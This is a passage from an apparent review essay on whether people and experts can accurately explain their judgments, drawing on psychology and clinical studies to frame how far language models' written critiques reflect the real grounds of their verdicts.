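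For ratings of intelligence, the readers' reports correlated at 0.94 with the true effects, and the outsiders' guesses at 0.98. The readers' reports were much less accurate for ratings of the applicant's likability (−0.31), sympathy (0.14) and flexibility (0.11). The readers' reports closely matched the outsiders' guesses for all four ratings. Nisbett and Wilson conclude that people report their reasons accurately when the common theory happens to be right, as it is for intelligence. They propose that a verbal report should count as evidence of awareness only if it is more accurate than what an outsider could say from a general description.

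This standard is useful for language models too. If a second model that sees only the code and the verdict would write the same explanation, the explanation is not evidence that the first model had access to its own reasons.

But all these experiments asked people what caused their judgments. A critique is a claim about the thing being judged, and it can be right whatever caused the verdict. A shopper swayed by position could still point out a real hole in one of the stockings. Confabulation is therefore mainly a problem for anyone who uses a rationale to learn how a judge works. It can also produce bad critiques, but a reader can catch those by checking them.

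### Objections to Nisbett and Wilson

Nisbett and Wilson admit that they chose situations in which they expected people to be wrong, but their own guesses about which influences would matter were no better than the participants' reports. They also accept that shoppers may have denied being influenced by position because they didn't want to look foolish.

Another difficulty is that the four-to-one ratio describes the group, not individual shoppers. Suppose that 40% of shoppers choose the right-most pair, but only 25% would if position didn't matter. Then as many as five in eight of those who chose it might have done so anyway, and they would be right to deny that position determined their choice. The interviewers couldn't tell which shoppers these were.

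In 1978, Smith and Miller objected that Nisbett and Wilson define causes in a way that denies participants access to them. Experimenters find the cause by comparing groups, but each participant has been in only one. Smith and Miller also called the thesis unfalsifiable. Nisbett and Wilson are vulnerable to this criticism because they attribute even accurate reports to commonly held theories that happen to fit.

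Smith and Miller also reanalysed the job-application experiment and found clear evidence that people did have access to their reasons. The original correlations are unreliable anyway because each covers only five facts about the applicant. With five points, a correlation must be above roughly 0.88 to differ reliably from zero, so correlations like 0.14 and 0.11 can't show that the readers knew nothing.

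*Subjects' access to cognitive processes* (1981) argues that Nisbett and Wilson reviewed earlier research selectively and that participants may have been responding to hints about what the experimenters wanted. It also argues that comparing participants with outsiders confounds the test. Someone who knows their own reasons and an outsider with good sense can both be right, in which case they will agree.

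*Telling Just What We Know* (2025) argues that the stocking experiment doesn't test introspection, because the psychological causes of a decision are different from the process of deciding. A shopper might know that they felt each pair in turn and compared the knit, without knowing that the order of the pairs affected their choice.

These objections are strong against the claim that people have no access to their reasons, but much weaker against the more modest claim that a sensible, confident explanation can leave out something that demonstrably shifted the judgment.

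### Choice blindness

Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, found a way to catch individual people giving reasons that couldn't be true. They showed 120 people pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face was more attractive. After some choices, the experimenter handed people their chosen photograph and asked why they had picked it. In three of the fifteen rounds, the experimenter used a card trick to hand them the rejected photograph instead.

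People noticed only 13% of the 354 swaps at the time, and no more than 26% counting those they mentioned later. They were no better at noticing when the two faces looked very different. Johansson told the British Psychological Society's research digest that interviews afterwards confirmed the effect, and that people weren't just afraid to say something odd was going on.

Most people explained the choice they hadn't made. Raters who didn't know which explanations followed a swap found both kinds equally confident, detailed and emotional. Some people cited features that only the wrong face had, such as dark hair when they had chosen a blonde. Others gave reasons that could only have applied to their original choice. For example, someone holding a picture of a solemn woman said they had chosen her because she smiled. So an individual explanation may partly reflect a real reason, but we can't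 tell whether it does from its tone or level of detail.

Hall (2010), in *Magic at the Marketplace*, reports similar results with jam and tea. Shoppers tasted or smelled two varieties and chose one. The experimenters then secretly switched the contents of the containers, so shoppers sampled the variety they had rejected while explaining their choice. Shoppers detected no more than a third of the switches overall, and no more than half even when the choice was between cinnamon-apple and bitter grapefruit jam.

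The experiments show that people can produce a normal-looking justification for whatever verdict they believe they gave. Saunders and colleagues similarly fill in "Yes" and then ask a model for its criticism. The experiments don't show that people usually invent their reasons. Someone who says they like the dark hair may be telling the truth about the face in front of them, and be wrong only about having chosen it. The choices were also trivial and had no right answer. A reviewer who has just rejected a proof because of an error in line 12 would presumably notice if someone handed it back as accepted.

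### Thinking aloud and explaining afterwards

Nisbett and Wilson mostly asked people afterward why they had done something. From 1980 on, the psychologists Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon argued that the validity of a verbal report depends on what the researcher asks for and when. On their account, people can report what is in working memory, the small store that holds whatever they are currently attending to. If a process never puts anything there, people can only infer it.

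Ericsson and Simon therefore recommend concurrent reports, in which participants think aloud during the task, saying whatever comes to mind without trying to describe or justify it. If the thoughts are already in words, speaking them should change nothing. If they are images, putting them into words may slow people down, but the thoughts should still come in the same order. Explaining, however, makes people look for information they wouldn't otherwise have attended to, which can change how they do the task.

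A retrospective report comes after the task. Ericsson and Simon accept such reports when the task took only a few seconds, the person reports at once, and the question is what they remember thinking. A general "why?" invites people to fill the gaps with theories, which is what Nisbett and Wilson say people do. The two pairs disagree less than they first appear to, because Nisbett and Wilson also grant that their studies don't rule out accurate reports from people who are interrupted in the middle of a process and trained to observe it.

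In 2011, Fox, Ericsson and Best pooled 94 studies, with nearly 3,500 participants, that compared people who spoke during a task with people who worked in silence. Thinking aloud had almost no effect on performance (r = −0.03). People who had to describe or explain their thoughts did better than the silent groups. Both kinds of report tended to slow people down.

A later experiment was large enough to look for subtler effects of thinking aloud. In *Scaling up the think-aloud method*, Wurgaft, Zhang and colleagues (2025) had 640 people think aloud and 60 work in silence as they played the Game of 24, which involves combining four numbers by arithmetic to make 24. On the problems that both groups received, the think-aloud group solved 49% and the silent group 53%, a difference just short of statistical significance (p = 0.067). Thinking aloud also added about seven seconds to an average time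 of 118 seconds. But the same problems were hard for both groups, which suggests that people were solving them in the same way.

One weakness is that Wurgaft and colleagues had to drop more than a fifth of the think-aloud trials, mostly because the recordings contained nothing relevant to the task. If people go quiet when they are struggling, or when the answer simply comes to them, the remaining trials aren't typical.

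Even a good think-aloud record leaves a lot out. A player who asks "Can I make 12?" has reported an intermediate goal, but not what made 12 come to mind. Nisbett and Wilson describe an acquaintance who claimed to know exactly how he had remembered his mother's maiden name. He said he had first thought of his uncle's last name, which was the same, but this doesn't explain how he remembered his uncle's name. When someone recognises a flaw at a glance, there may be no intermediate steps, and thinking aloud would then yield only the verdict.

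Text that a model writes before its verdict is timed like a concurrent report, and a reason it adds afterwards is timed like a retrospective one. The resemblance may be limited to timing, because Ericsson and Simon's argument rests on a theory of human working memory.

### When describing a face makes it harder to recognise

Fox and colleagues found that explaining tends to help, but describing can hurt performance when the task depends on something hard to put into words. In 1990, Schooler and Engstler-Schooler showed people a video of a bank robbery. Some then spent five minutes describing the robber's face, while others did an unrelated task. Those who described the face were about 25 percentage points less likely to pick the robber out of a line-up. Schooler and Engstler-Schooler called this verbal overshadowing and suggested that the description interferes with a visual memory it can't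 fully capture.

Later studies mostly found smaller effects, so in 2014 a group of laboratories repeated the experiment in two versions, with more than 20 laboratories running each, under a shared plan registered in advance. When people described the robber right after the video and saw the line-up 20 minutes later, the description made them 4 percentage points less likely to identify him. When they waited 20 minutes, described him and then went almost straight to the line-up, it made them 16 points less likely. The effect is real, but its size depends heavily on timing, and even the larger drop is well below the original one.

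It is less clear that describing a face damages the memory of it. In 2004, Clare and Lewandowsky found that people who had described the face became more reluctant to pick anyone, and that the effect disappeared when the instructions required them to choose. On this reading, describing the face did not damage the memory but made people want to be surer before picking someone. GPT-4o may likewise have only become stricter in Jin and Chen's test. Making it choose between a correct and a flawed program would show whether it had, because a general reluctance to approve programs can't affect that choice.

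### Learning a grammar without being able to state it

None of the experiments so far measured how well people could say what makes an answer right or wrong. Experiments on artificial grammars come closer, because definite rules determine the correct answers to their questions.

In 1967, the psychologist Arthur Reber generated strings of letters from a small network of points connected by arrows, each labelled with a letter. A string was grammatical if it matched the letters along a path from the entrance to an exit. A simple network might allow strings to start with T or V, repeat P any number of times, and end only in S. Participants memorised some grammatical strings without knowing there were rules. Reber then told them about the rules and asked them to judge which new strings were grammatical. They got about 79% right, where guessing would have given 50%, but couldn't state the rules.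 Reber called this implicit learning and argued that people had unconsciously learned the abstract structure of the grammar.

Later researchers suspected that people could say what they knew, but that Reber had asked them for something they didn't know. In 1984, Dulany, Carlson and Dewey asked participants to mark the letters in each string that made it acceptable or unacceptable. They treated each mark as a small rule, such as "strings that begin with TP are fine", and found that these rules could account for how accurately people had sorted the strings. Reber and colleagues replied that the instructions forced people to mark something, so the marks could have been guesses prompted by a vague feeling about the whole string.

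Perruchet and Pacteau (1990) gave one group only the pairs of letters that occurred in the strings. This group later sorted new strings about as well as people who had memorised complete ones, except when a string began with a forbidden letter. People were good at rejecting strings that contained a pair they had never seen. They did much worse when every pair was familiar but some were in the wrong place, a mistake that anyone who knew the grammar would have caught. When shown individual pairs, people could say which ones were familiar.

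Shanks and St. John (1994) drew from such results two requirements for showing that learning is unconscious. Researchers have to ask about the information people actually used, which may not be the rule the experimenter had in mind. The question also has to be as sensitive as the task itself. Stating the rules is a much harder test than sorting, because people may leave out anything they are unsure of. They concluded that no experiment had convincingly met both requirements.

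Related experiments study people who learn to predict an outcome, such as the weather, from several unreliable cues. Earlier researchers had claimed that people could do this well without any insight into how they did it. *Insight and strategy in multiple-cue learning* (2006) reports three experiments that re-examined this claim with new measures of what people knew about the task and their own judgments. Participants who learned a task with four cues had accurate knowledge of it.

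Other findings suggest that part of the gap is real. In 1995, Dienes and colleagues found that people sorted strings above chance even when they believed they were guessing, although a person with a faint conscious hunch might also call it a guess. In 1989, Mathews and colleagues stopped people at intervals during the task and asked them to explain to an unseen partner how to sort the strings. Other people then sorted strings using only these instructions. They did better than chance and improved as their instructors gained experience, but they never did as well as the instructors. A critique has to do something close to what these instructions did, since its words must let somebody else reach the right judgment.

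The dispute affects how researchers should score critiques. If a model calls a function unsafe but says only that one line looks unusual, a researcher looking for the name of the bug will record a failure, even though the model may have reported everything it relied on. If it did, it can't name the bug because its verdict rests on fragments and familiarity, much like the hundred weak cues, and better questions would reveal those cues but not the bug.

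### Stated weights and fitted weights

Researchers can also measure how well people know the importance that they give to different pieces of information. In a policy-capturing study, a person judges many cases that vary in known ways, and the researcher fits an equation to the judgments:

```
judgment = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + … + bₙxₙ
```

Each x is a piece of information, such as a patient's cholesterol level, and each b is the weight that best reproduces the person's judgments. The person also states their own weights, often by dividing 100 points among the pieces of information. The researcher then compares the two sets of weights.

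Slovic and Lichtenstein reviewed the early studies in 1971 and found serious discrepancies between stated and fitted weights in every study that allowed a comparison. People tended to overstate the importance of minor information and understate that of the one or two things that mattered most. In an experiment that Summers and colleagues published in 1970, 98% of participants said they had used all four pieces of information, but only 26% had. Nisbett and Wilson, however, were struck by how much the stated and fitted weights agreed, since they had found so little accuracy elsewhere. Most of the participants in these studies were clinical psychologists or stockbrokers, and Nisbett and Wilson suspected them of reciting rules they had learned in training.

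Later studies gave very uneven results. Reilly and Doherty had students assess jobs using 19 pieces of information. The reported correlation between stated and fitted weights averaged 0.20 when students stated their weights before the task and 0.44 when they stated them afterwards. In one condition of a later experiment, in which students assessed possible room-mates, the correlation was about 0.73. Even perfect self-knowledge wouldn't produce a correlation of 1 in such studies, because people are inconsistent and the fitted weights contain errors.

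Reilly and Doherty also showed students the fitted weights of everyone in a group and asked them to pick out their own. The students succeeded far more often than chance, which suggested that people know their policies better than they can state them. That would be a small discriminator–critique gap in self-knowledge.

*Measuring Doctors' Self-insight into their Treatment Decisions* (2000) tested whether 32 British family doctors could recognise how they made prescribing decisions. The doctors had judged whether they would prescribe certain drugs to a long series of imaginary patients, and researchers used these decisions to estimate how much weight each doctor gave to each piece of patient information. Months later, the doctors looked at bar charts of twelve doctors' weights and had three guesses at which was theirs. For cholesterol-lowering drugs, 17 of 30 doctors found the chart fitted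 to their decisions, and for migraine drugs, 12 of 30 did. Random guessing would succeed a quarter of the time. The doctors were no better at recognising the weights they had stated themselves.

These results don't establish that the doctors had hidden knowledge of their own policies. Picking one chart from twelve takes much less information than producing thirteen weights. A doctor could succeed by remembering one unusual feature, or by choosing the chart that looked most like good practice. And if recognition drew on self-knowledge, the doctors who recognized their own charts should have been better at stating their weights. They were only slightly better, with an average correlation of 0.68 against 0.63 for cholesterol drugs, and the difference wasn't statistically significant.

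A second experiment recorded which information 30 doctors chose to look at. The weights they stated resembled the pattern of what they looked at, but not the weights fitted to their decisions. So the doctors may have been reporting what they had paid attention to, which fits Ericsson and Simon's account. A doctor can know that they looked at a patient's age without knowing how much it affected their decision.

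The best recent evidence is more favourable to self-knowledge. Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025), in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, point out that studies in the 1970s and 1980s assumed that everyone weighs all the information and adds it together. Many people instead use a shortcut, such as going by a single feature. Morris and colleagues fitted several decision methods to each person's choices and found that only 40% of participants weighed and added all the information.

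Morris and colleagues had participants make 100 choices between homes to rent, or between films, that differed on nine features. The weights people said they gave the features had an average correlation with the weights fitted to their choices of 0.80 and 0.86 in two experiments with homes, and 0.57 with films. Around half of those choosing homes relied on a single feature, which is easy to report, but without them the averages were still 0.75 and 0.82. People were less good at saying which method they had used to choose. Between 35% and 47% identified it correctly, compared with about 17% expected from guessing. Morris and colleagues also described the experiment with homes to 147 decision scientists, who predicted an average correlation of 0.44 for the weights. None guessed higher than 0.80.

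Morris and colleagues also applied Nisbett and Wilson's test. They showed each outsider all the choices one participant made and paid the outsider for accurately reporting that person's weights. The participants, who had no incentive for accuracy, still did better. Their stated weights explained twice as much of the variation in the fitted weights as the outsiders' did for homes, and five times as much for films. This is good evidence that people know something about their own choices that an observer can't infer from the choices and common sense.

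But the conditions were about as easy as they could be. Participants knew from the start that they should pay attention to how they chose, and they had a list of the nine features. Accuracy also varied from nearly perfect to worse than chance, and people who considered themselves insightful were no more accurate.

### What carries over to experts

Most participants in these experiments were students, shoppers or online volunteers doing something they had never done before, so the results can't settle how well experts can explain their judgments. Experts might do much better than a student sorting letter strings, because they have seen thousands of cases, have often found out whether they were right, and have words for things a beginner can't name. But they might do worse if expertise means no longer relying on rules, as Dreyfus and Dreyfus think.

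In 1985, Chaput de Saintonge and Hattersley asked six doctors how they decided whether to prescribe antibiotics for ear infections. The doctors' stated policies were more alike than the policies fitted to their actual decisions. This suggests they may have been partly repeating what they had all learned, though the sample was small.

Even studies of experts usually leave out the hardest part of the work, which is noticing what matters. The doctors received each imaginary patient as a short list of facts that the researchers had chosen. A doctor at a bedside has to pick out the relevant facts, and may be responding to something that would never appear on a list, such as the way a patient is sitting. Someone critiquing a program likewise has to find the faulty line among hundreds of sound ones, rather than rate nine labelled features. High accuracy on Morris and colleagues' task is therefore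 weak evidence about whether a reviewer could explain a suspicion about unfamiliar code. Field studies of working experts include this open-ended search but lack the control that lets an experimenter prove an explanation wrong.

We also can't apply these percentages to experts, for example by inferring how often a radiologist would defend a diagnosis they never made from the fact that people miss most swaps between photographs of strangers. A comparison with language models requires measuring both how often experts spot a flaw and how often they can state it, on the same pieces of work, and none of these experiments did that. One could do it by giving experts work from their own field, some of it with a known flaw, and checking whether colleagues can find the flaw from the written explanations alone. Mathews and colleagues did something similar, but with letter strings and beginners.

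## Field studies of experts who sense trouble before they can explain it

One way to test how much of an expert's skill can be put into words is to give novices written instructions and see how well they do. Biederman and Shiffrar (1987), in *Sexing Day-Old Chicks*, tried this with telling male chicks from female ones, a skill that philosophers and psychologists often cite as one its own experts can't explain.

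### One page of instructions for sexing chicks

Egg producers don't want to feed male chicks, but a bird's feathers don't show its sex until it is five or six weeks old. Since the 1920s, professional sexers have been able to tell within hours of hatching by opening the chick's vent and looking at a bump about the size of a pinhead. They look for around half a second and get more than 98% of birds right. Horsey (2002) reports in *The art of chicken sexing* that sexers often say they have no idea how they decide. One said of a chick, "There was nothing there but I knew it was a cockerel."

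Biederman and Shiffrar began by watching Heimer Carlson, who had sexed 55 million chicks in 50 years, at work. They asked him to circle the critical region in 18 photographs. When they compared the circled regions, they noticed that a bump there was convex in males and flat or concave in females. Carlson agreed when they showed him a sketch. They then wrote a single page explaining where to find the bump and that it looks round, like a ball or a watermelon, in males and flat or pointed in females.

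Students and academics who had never sexed a chick got 60.5% of the photographs right. After about a minute with the page, they got 84%. A comparison group that tried again without it fell from 59% to 54%. Five professionals, who had done the job full-time for an average of 24 years, got 72%.

The novices would not have beaten the professionals in a hatchery. The photographs came from articles about rare and difficult types. When Biederman and Shiffrar weighted them by how often each type occurs, the professionals' score rose to 84% and the novices' to 90%. Professionals can also press on a live chick's bump and watch it change shape. The rule came from the same 18 photographs that the novices sorted, so the novices' scores may overstate how well it works.

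The pattern of mistakes is better evidence that the page of instructions captured what professionals use. Before the novices read it, the difficulty of each photograph for them correlated only weakly with its difficulty for professionals (0.21). Afterwards the correlation was 0.82, higher than the correlation between two random halves of the professional group. In one photograph, a female's concave bump looked convex, and all five professionals called her male, as someone following the written rule would.

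Once an expert showed them where to look, an outsider could write down a large part of a supposedly inexpressible skill. Chick sexers could probably have put much of it into words all along, since some already described males as "round" and females as "pointy". But none remembered seeing a simple diagram during training. They had learned by sorting live birds while an expert checked the results. Much of this knowledge was what Collins calls relational, meaning that people could have explained it but mostly didn't.

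The page left out the rare types, which take the longest to learn. One professional said there were 45 types of each sex, and another had heard of more than a thousand. The professionals reached 95% accuracy after about two and a half months, but needed roughly three years, at about a million birds a year, to reach their best. The rare types matter in practice because mistakes can be expensive. One hatchery in the 1960s paid sexers a cent for each correct bird and charged them 35 cents for each mistake, so they had to be right about 97% of the time to earn anything.

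Horsey argues that experts who seem to recognise something as a whole are still using separate cues that they can't observe in themselves. When experimenters asked people whether a word named a flower, they often said yes to "rows", which sounds like "rose". This suggests that they were turning letters into sounds without noticing, although most people think they recognise written words at a glance. Bird-watchers identify distant birds by an overall look that they call "jizz", and they generally want to confirm such identifications. Horsey tells of a crowd that gathered to see a wading bird with a jizz nobody recognised. When it landed nearby, they saw that it was a very common species that had lost its tail. The watchers were right that something about the bird was odd, but they couldn't say what until they could examine its parts.

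### Half a second with a mammogram

Radiologists sometimes say that a mammogram, an X-ray of the breast, looks bad before they have found anything wrong in it. Researchers test this by briefly showing a radiologist the image, asking how suspicious it looks, and then asking the radiologist to click where the abnormality was on a blank outline of the breast. The click adds a minimal critique to the rating's verdict by locating the problem.

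In an experiment published in 2013, 55 radiologists viewed mammograms, half of which contained subtle abnormalities, and rated how suspicious they looked. Their score was how often they rated a randomly chosen abnormal image as more suspicious than a randomly chosen normal one, so guessing would give 50%. They scored 64% after a quarter of a second and 72% after two seconds. Fifteen of them also tried to locate the abnormality after half a second. Even on the images they had correctly rated abnormal, they clicked in the right place only 15% of the time, no better than clicking at random. They were no better at locating abnormalities when they were more confident.

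Carrigan, Wardle and Rich (2018), in *Finding cancer in mammograms*, doubted that radiologists were detecting abnormalities without any idea where they were. A failure to beat chance isn't evidence that people know nothing, and a click just outside the abnormal area counts as a complete miss. They showed 160 images to 12 experienced readers. Half the images contained a single mass, which is harder to see when the breast tissue is dense. When readers correctly reported a mass, they clicked on it this often:

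| Breast tissue | Quarter of a second | One second |
|---|---|---|
| Low density | 35% | 55% |
| High density | 11% | 24% |

Random clicks would have hit the mass 4.4% of the time. Many of the misses were close. When clicks within a margin around each mass counted as hits, readers succeeded on 20% of the dense images after a quarter of a second, compared with 9% for random clicks.

Carrigan and colleagues also point out that lucky guesses can look like detection without localisation. If a reader sees the mass in 6 of 20 abnormal images and reports a mass in 30% of the images where they see nothing, they will be right by luck on about four of the other 14. They will usually click in the wrong place on those four, so an experimenter would count about four detections without localisation, even though the reader detected nothing in those images. For the dense images, Carrigan and colleagues found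 no more of these cases than guessing would produce. Counts of a model's correct verdicts with wrong explanations need the same correction for guessing, particularly if the model rejects as readily as GPT-4.1 did in Mahmud's test.

This objection doesn't explain all of the radiologists' ability, because they can also do the task when there is nothing to locate. Evans, Haygood and colleagues (2016), in *A half-second glimpse often lets radiologists identify breast cancer cases*, showed radiologists single breasts for half a second. On images with a visible cancer, their d′, a standard measure of how well people separate two categories, was 1.16. This corresponds to a score of about 79% if the ratings for both kinds of image follow bell curves of the same width. Some other images showed only the apparently healthy breast of a woman with cancer in the opposite one. Radiologists still distinguished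 these from the breasts of women without cancer, with a score of about 66%.

The signal seems to be spread thinly through the tissue. When Evans and colleagues cut out patches covering about an eighth of a breast and containing no visible cancer, radiologists scored around 60% on them. Eight such patches would together allow a score of 75% to 79% if each provided independent evidence. Radiologists did worse than that on whole healthy breasts, so the patches probably repeat much of the same information. Combining many weak cues improves accuracy, but less so when the cues overlap. Evans and colleagues also found that the signal lies mostly in fine texture. Filtering out the fine detail reduced the score from about 77% to 57%. Ratings of breast density hardly correlated with how suspicious an image seemed, so the radiologists were probably not just reacting to dense tissue.

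Later experiments tested images taken before the cancer was visible. Brennan, Gandomkar and colleagues (2018), in *Radiologists can detect the 'gist' of breast cancer before any overt signs*, had 23 readers view 200 mammograms for half a second each. Forty showed no sign of cancer, even in hindsight, but came from women who later developed it. The median score on these was 55.5%, compared with 81% for images that contained a cancer. Twenty of the 23 readers scored above 50%, and the best scored 67%. Readers who did well on the visible cancers also tended to do well on these earlier images, which suggests the small effect is real. Evans, Culpan and Wolfe (2019), in *Detecting the "gist" of breast cancer in mammograms*, also report above-chance performance by 59 observers on images taken three years before a cancer was visible.

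A score of 55.5% is far too low to guide decisions about an individual woman. Radiologists score the equivalent of 96% to 98% when they have unlimited time and the cancers are visible. More time does not seem to help much with the weak signal, however. Raat, Farr and colleagues (2021) compared half-second viewing with unlimited viewing in *Comparable prediction of breast cancer risk from a glimpse* and found no consistent difference.

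These experiments therefore combine two abilities. When an image contains a distinct mass, readers who notice it usually have some idea where it is, and the gap between detecting and locating may come mostly from imprecise clicks and luck. Readers can also pick up a faint difference in texture that goes with a higher risk when the image contains no visible cancer, but they can't point to a flaw because they haven't seen one. If asked for a location, they would still click somewhere, but that would send a colleague to look at healthy tissue.

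People can learn this signal without being told what it is. In *Using global feedback to induce learning of gist of abnormality in mammograms*, Raat, Kyle-Davidson and Evans (2023) gave 15 people with no medical training nine practice sessions, telling them only whether each image was normal or abnormal. Twelve improved on every kind of abnormal image, including those with no visible cancer. Developers train many reward models with similar overall feedback.

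Software can find early signs of breast cancer too. The ASCO Post's *Can AI Provide an Early Alert for Breast Cancer Before Diagnosis* describes a Swedish study of three commercial programs. At a setting that wrongly flags one healthy woman in ten, the programs flagged up to 19.7% of future patients six years before diagnosis, about twice as many as random flagging would.

### Nurses' worry as a warning sign

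Many hospitals use charts that turn a patient's vital signs, such as pulse and blood pressure, into a score. *When Nurses Worry* describes one such chart, Q-ADDS. A score of three on this chart may mean that the nurse repeats the measurements within an hour, and a score of eight requires an emergency call. A nurse who knows the patient may sense that something is wrong while the score is still low.

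*Nurses' worry or concern and early recognition of deteriorating patients* (Douw, Schoonhoven and colleagues, 2015) reports that nurses often recognise deterioration through intuition rather than routine measurements. Some hospitals therefore include worry or concern among the criteria for calling a rapid-response team, which comes to the bedside to assess a patient who may be deteriorating. Under such a rule, nurses who might otherwise wait for an abnormal measurement can call the team as soon as they are worried. The rule also addresses an obstacle to timely help identified in *When Nurses Worry*, which is that nurses sometimes keep their concerns to themselves.

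It is harder to establish how accurate these worries are. Gentil, Nascimento and colleagues (2025), in *Nurse worry as a trigger for rapid response team activation improving outcomes*, define nurse worry as clinical reasoning combined with intuition "that precedes the patient's clinical deterioration". Taken literally, this definition rules out false alarms, because a worry about a patient who stays well wouldn't count as nurse worry. Measuring false alarms requires nurses to record their worries before anyone knows whether the patient will deteriorate.

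In *The fifth vital sign?*, Romero-Brufau, Gaines and colleagues (2019) had nurses on two medical and two surgical units rate their worry about each patient on a five-point scale at the start of every shift, and again if it changed. The researchers report that these ratings predicted deterioration within 24 hours. The data covered 31,159 patient-shifts (one patient during one shift) and 169 outcome events, or about one event per 184 patient-shifts.

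When events are this rare, even a good judge will raise many false alarms. Cabrera, Thomas and colleagues (2015), in *Accuracy of 'My Gut Feeling'*, tested emergency doctors who saw a patient's main complaint and vital signs and observed the patient briefly. The doctors identified 74% of the seriously ill patients and correctly cleared 83% of the others. About 70% of the patients they called sick were seriously ill, partly because around a third of all patients in the study were. If ward nurses were equally accurate and one patient-shift in 184 led to an event, they would raise roughly 40 false alarms for every true one. Real nurses may do better or worse, but judging an alarm's reliability requires knowing how common the problem is.

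Counting transfers to intensive care as deterioration can also make nurses' worry look more accurate than it is, because a worried nurse may call the team, which then transfers the patient as a precaution. Romero-Brufau and colleagues guarded against this to some extent by having three reviewers evaluate cases as well as tracking transfers.

A high rate of false alarms may still be acceptable if a visit takes a few minutes and a missed deterioration can be fatal. The nurse doesn't need to explain the worry because the team can examine the patient. Unexplained warnings work much less well when checking them takes days, as it might for a large program.

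### Interviews that draw out the cues

Gary Klein, a psychologist who studies experts at work, and Daniel Kahneman, known for documenting errors of judgment, spent several years trying to work out when to trust professional intuition. Their 2009 paper, *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, describes a 1993 study by Crandall and Getchell-Reiter of nurses in a neonatal intensive care unit. The nurses could detect life-threatening infections in babies before blood tests came back positive, but at first they couldn't say how.

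Crandall and Getchell-Reiter used cognitive task analysis, a set of interview methods for finding out what cues and circumstances guide an expert. They asked the nurses about specific incidents rather than about how to recognise infection in general. From these accounts they compiled cues and patterns, some of which had not yet appeared in the medical or nursing literature. A few were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults. Crandall and Gamblian later confirmed the findings with nurses at another hospital and turned them into a training programme.

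Kahneman and Klein accept Nisbett and Wilson's conclusion that people can't reliably explain why they made a decision. The interviewer therefore asks what the expert noticed and did, and infers the reasons. The neonatal results are evidence against the stronger claim that such accounts only repeat common beliefs, because nurses named signs that weren't in the textbook.

But the interviews don't establish that each cue influenced the nurses, or that it predicts infection. Nurses may remember the times they were right more readily than the times they worried about a healthy baby. Agreement between two hospitals doesn't rule this out, since nurses at both could have the same bias. A better test, modeled on Biederman and Shiffrar's, would be to give beginners the written cues and count how many infections they catch and how many false alarms they raise.

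Klein, Calderwood and Clinton-Cirocco (1986) interviewed fire commanders, expecting to find that they compared two options when under time pressure. Commanders usually considered only one. The situation reminded them of earlier fires and brought a plan to mind, which they then imagined carrying out. If the plan seemed likely to fail, they changed it or moved on to the next most plausible one. Klein calls this recognition-primed decision making.

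One of the two parts of the process should be easier to explain than the other. A commander may not know what made a building look close to collapse, but after imagining a crew climbing the stairs and finding the floor gone, the commander can state that objection to the plan. An expert's criticism might therefore come from a deliberate check that follows the hunch, even when the expert can't explain the hunch itself.

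Klein also developed a method, the premortem, that makes people look for such objections. A team describes its plan, imagines that the plan has ended in disaster, and spends two minutes writing down why. Kahneman and Klein cite research suggesting that people come up with more criticisms when told an outcome is certain. But people will also find reasons for the failure of a good plan, the same drawback as with the filled-in "Yes" that Saunders and colleagues used.

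Experts often need an interviewer because doing a job well doesn't make someone good at teaching it. According to Horsey, when Britain needed to train people to recognise aircraft in 1940, the enthusiasts who were already good at it had no idea how they had learned or how to pass on the skill. The training centres had to develop their methods partly by trial and error. Modern courses direct soldiers' attention to specific features.

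### When an unexplained judgment deserves trust

Kahneman and Klein give two conditions for developing skilled intuition. First, the environment has to be regular enough to provide valid cues, such as changes in a baby that reliably come before an infection becomes obvious. Second, the person needs enough opportunity to learn those cues through long practice and quick, clear feedback. The person doesn't have to know what the cues are, so a hunch can deserve trust even when they can't explain it, but it should come from someone who was able to learn from their mistakes.

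Some jobs offer few reliable clues for experts to learn from. Kahneman and Klein doubt that anyone can learn to predict an individual stock's future price from public information, because the current price would already reflect any useful clue. They also cite Philip Tetlock's long study of political and economic forecasters, who were no better at long-term predictions than untrained newspaper readers. An earlier review by James Shanteau found poor performance among experienced stockbrokers, clinical psychologists, college admissions officers, court judges and intelligence analysts, and good performance among livestock judges, test pilots, accountants and chess masters.

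Experience can also teach the wrong lesson. Kahneman and Klein retell the story of an early 20th-century doctor who often sensed that certain patients were about to develop typhoid. He checked by feeling their tongues without washing his hands between patients, which spread the disease. Many of them fell ill, and he became more confident in his intuition.

Chick sexers have exceptionally good feedback. When they disagree about a bird, they can cut it open and look, and their pay depends on every answer. Before the 1920s, a farmer who guessed a chick's sex had to wait weeks to find out, which may help explain why nobody discovered the cue in thousands of years of poultry farming. A radiologist who clears a mammogram may learn only years later, or never, that a cancer followed. In *Understanding pre-hospital blood transfusion decision-making for injured patients*, expert clinicians mention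 incomplete feedback among the reasons it is hard to judge whether someone is bleeding badly. They could still name many visual and other unmeasured signs they use, so being able to list cues doesn't guarantee that anyone has checked them.

Even where the cues are valid, experts may use them inconsistently. In a 1970 study, Lewis Goldberg had 29 clinicians decide from personality tests whether patients were psychotic or neurotic, and fitted an equation to each clinician's decisions. On new patients, the equations were almost always more accurate than the clinicians they imitated, because an equation gives the same answer whenever the information is the same. A later review of 136 comparisons in psychology and medicine found that formulas did better than human judges in 63, about equally well in 65, and worse in only eight. Kahneman and Klein attribute the formulas' advantage to environments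 where the cues are weak and uncertain, because people have the most trouble using such cues consistently.

Trust in an expert also has to be specific to the task. Kahneman and Klein think professionals are normally skilled at some parts of their work and unskilled at others. Auditors may judge accounts receivable well and signs of fraud badly, and weather forecasters are better at predicting temperature than hail. Professionals may not notice when they have moved from a task they are skilled at to one they are not. When Kahneman assessed candidates for officer training in the Israeli army, he felt certain that he understood each one, even after statistics showed that his predictions were almost worthless. Kahneman and Klein regard noticing that a case is unfamiliar as a mark of real expertise, but they conclude that people, including experts, are poor at telling which of their intuitions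 are correct.

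## The first measurement of the gap in language models

The mammogram experiments compared how often radiologists recognise an abnormal image with how often they can point to the abnormality. In 2022, Saunders and colleagues at OpenAI made a similar comparison for five GPT-3-style language models of differing capability, except that the models had to describe the flaw in words. Those models are long obsolete, so their scores are no guide to current ones. The method still matters, because what the gap means depends on how researchers measure it.

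### One model for answering, judging and criticising

The main task was topic-based summarisation, in which a model summarises one aspect of a passage, such as a short story, a Wikipedia page or a news article. Contractors, known as labellers, wrote over 6,000 questions and matching summaries, then criticised model-written summaries. Each criticism had to make one specific point, so "This answer could be better" wasn't acceptable.

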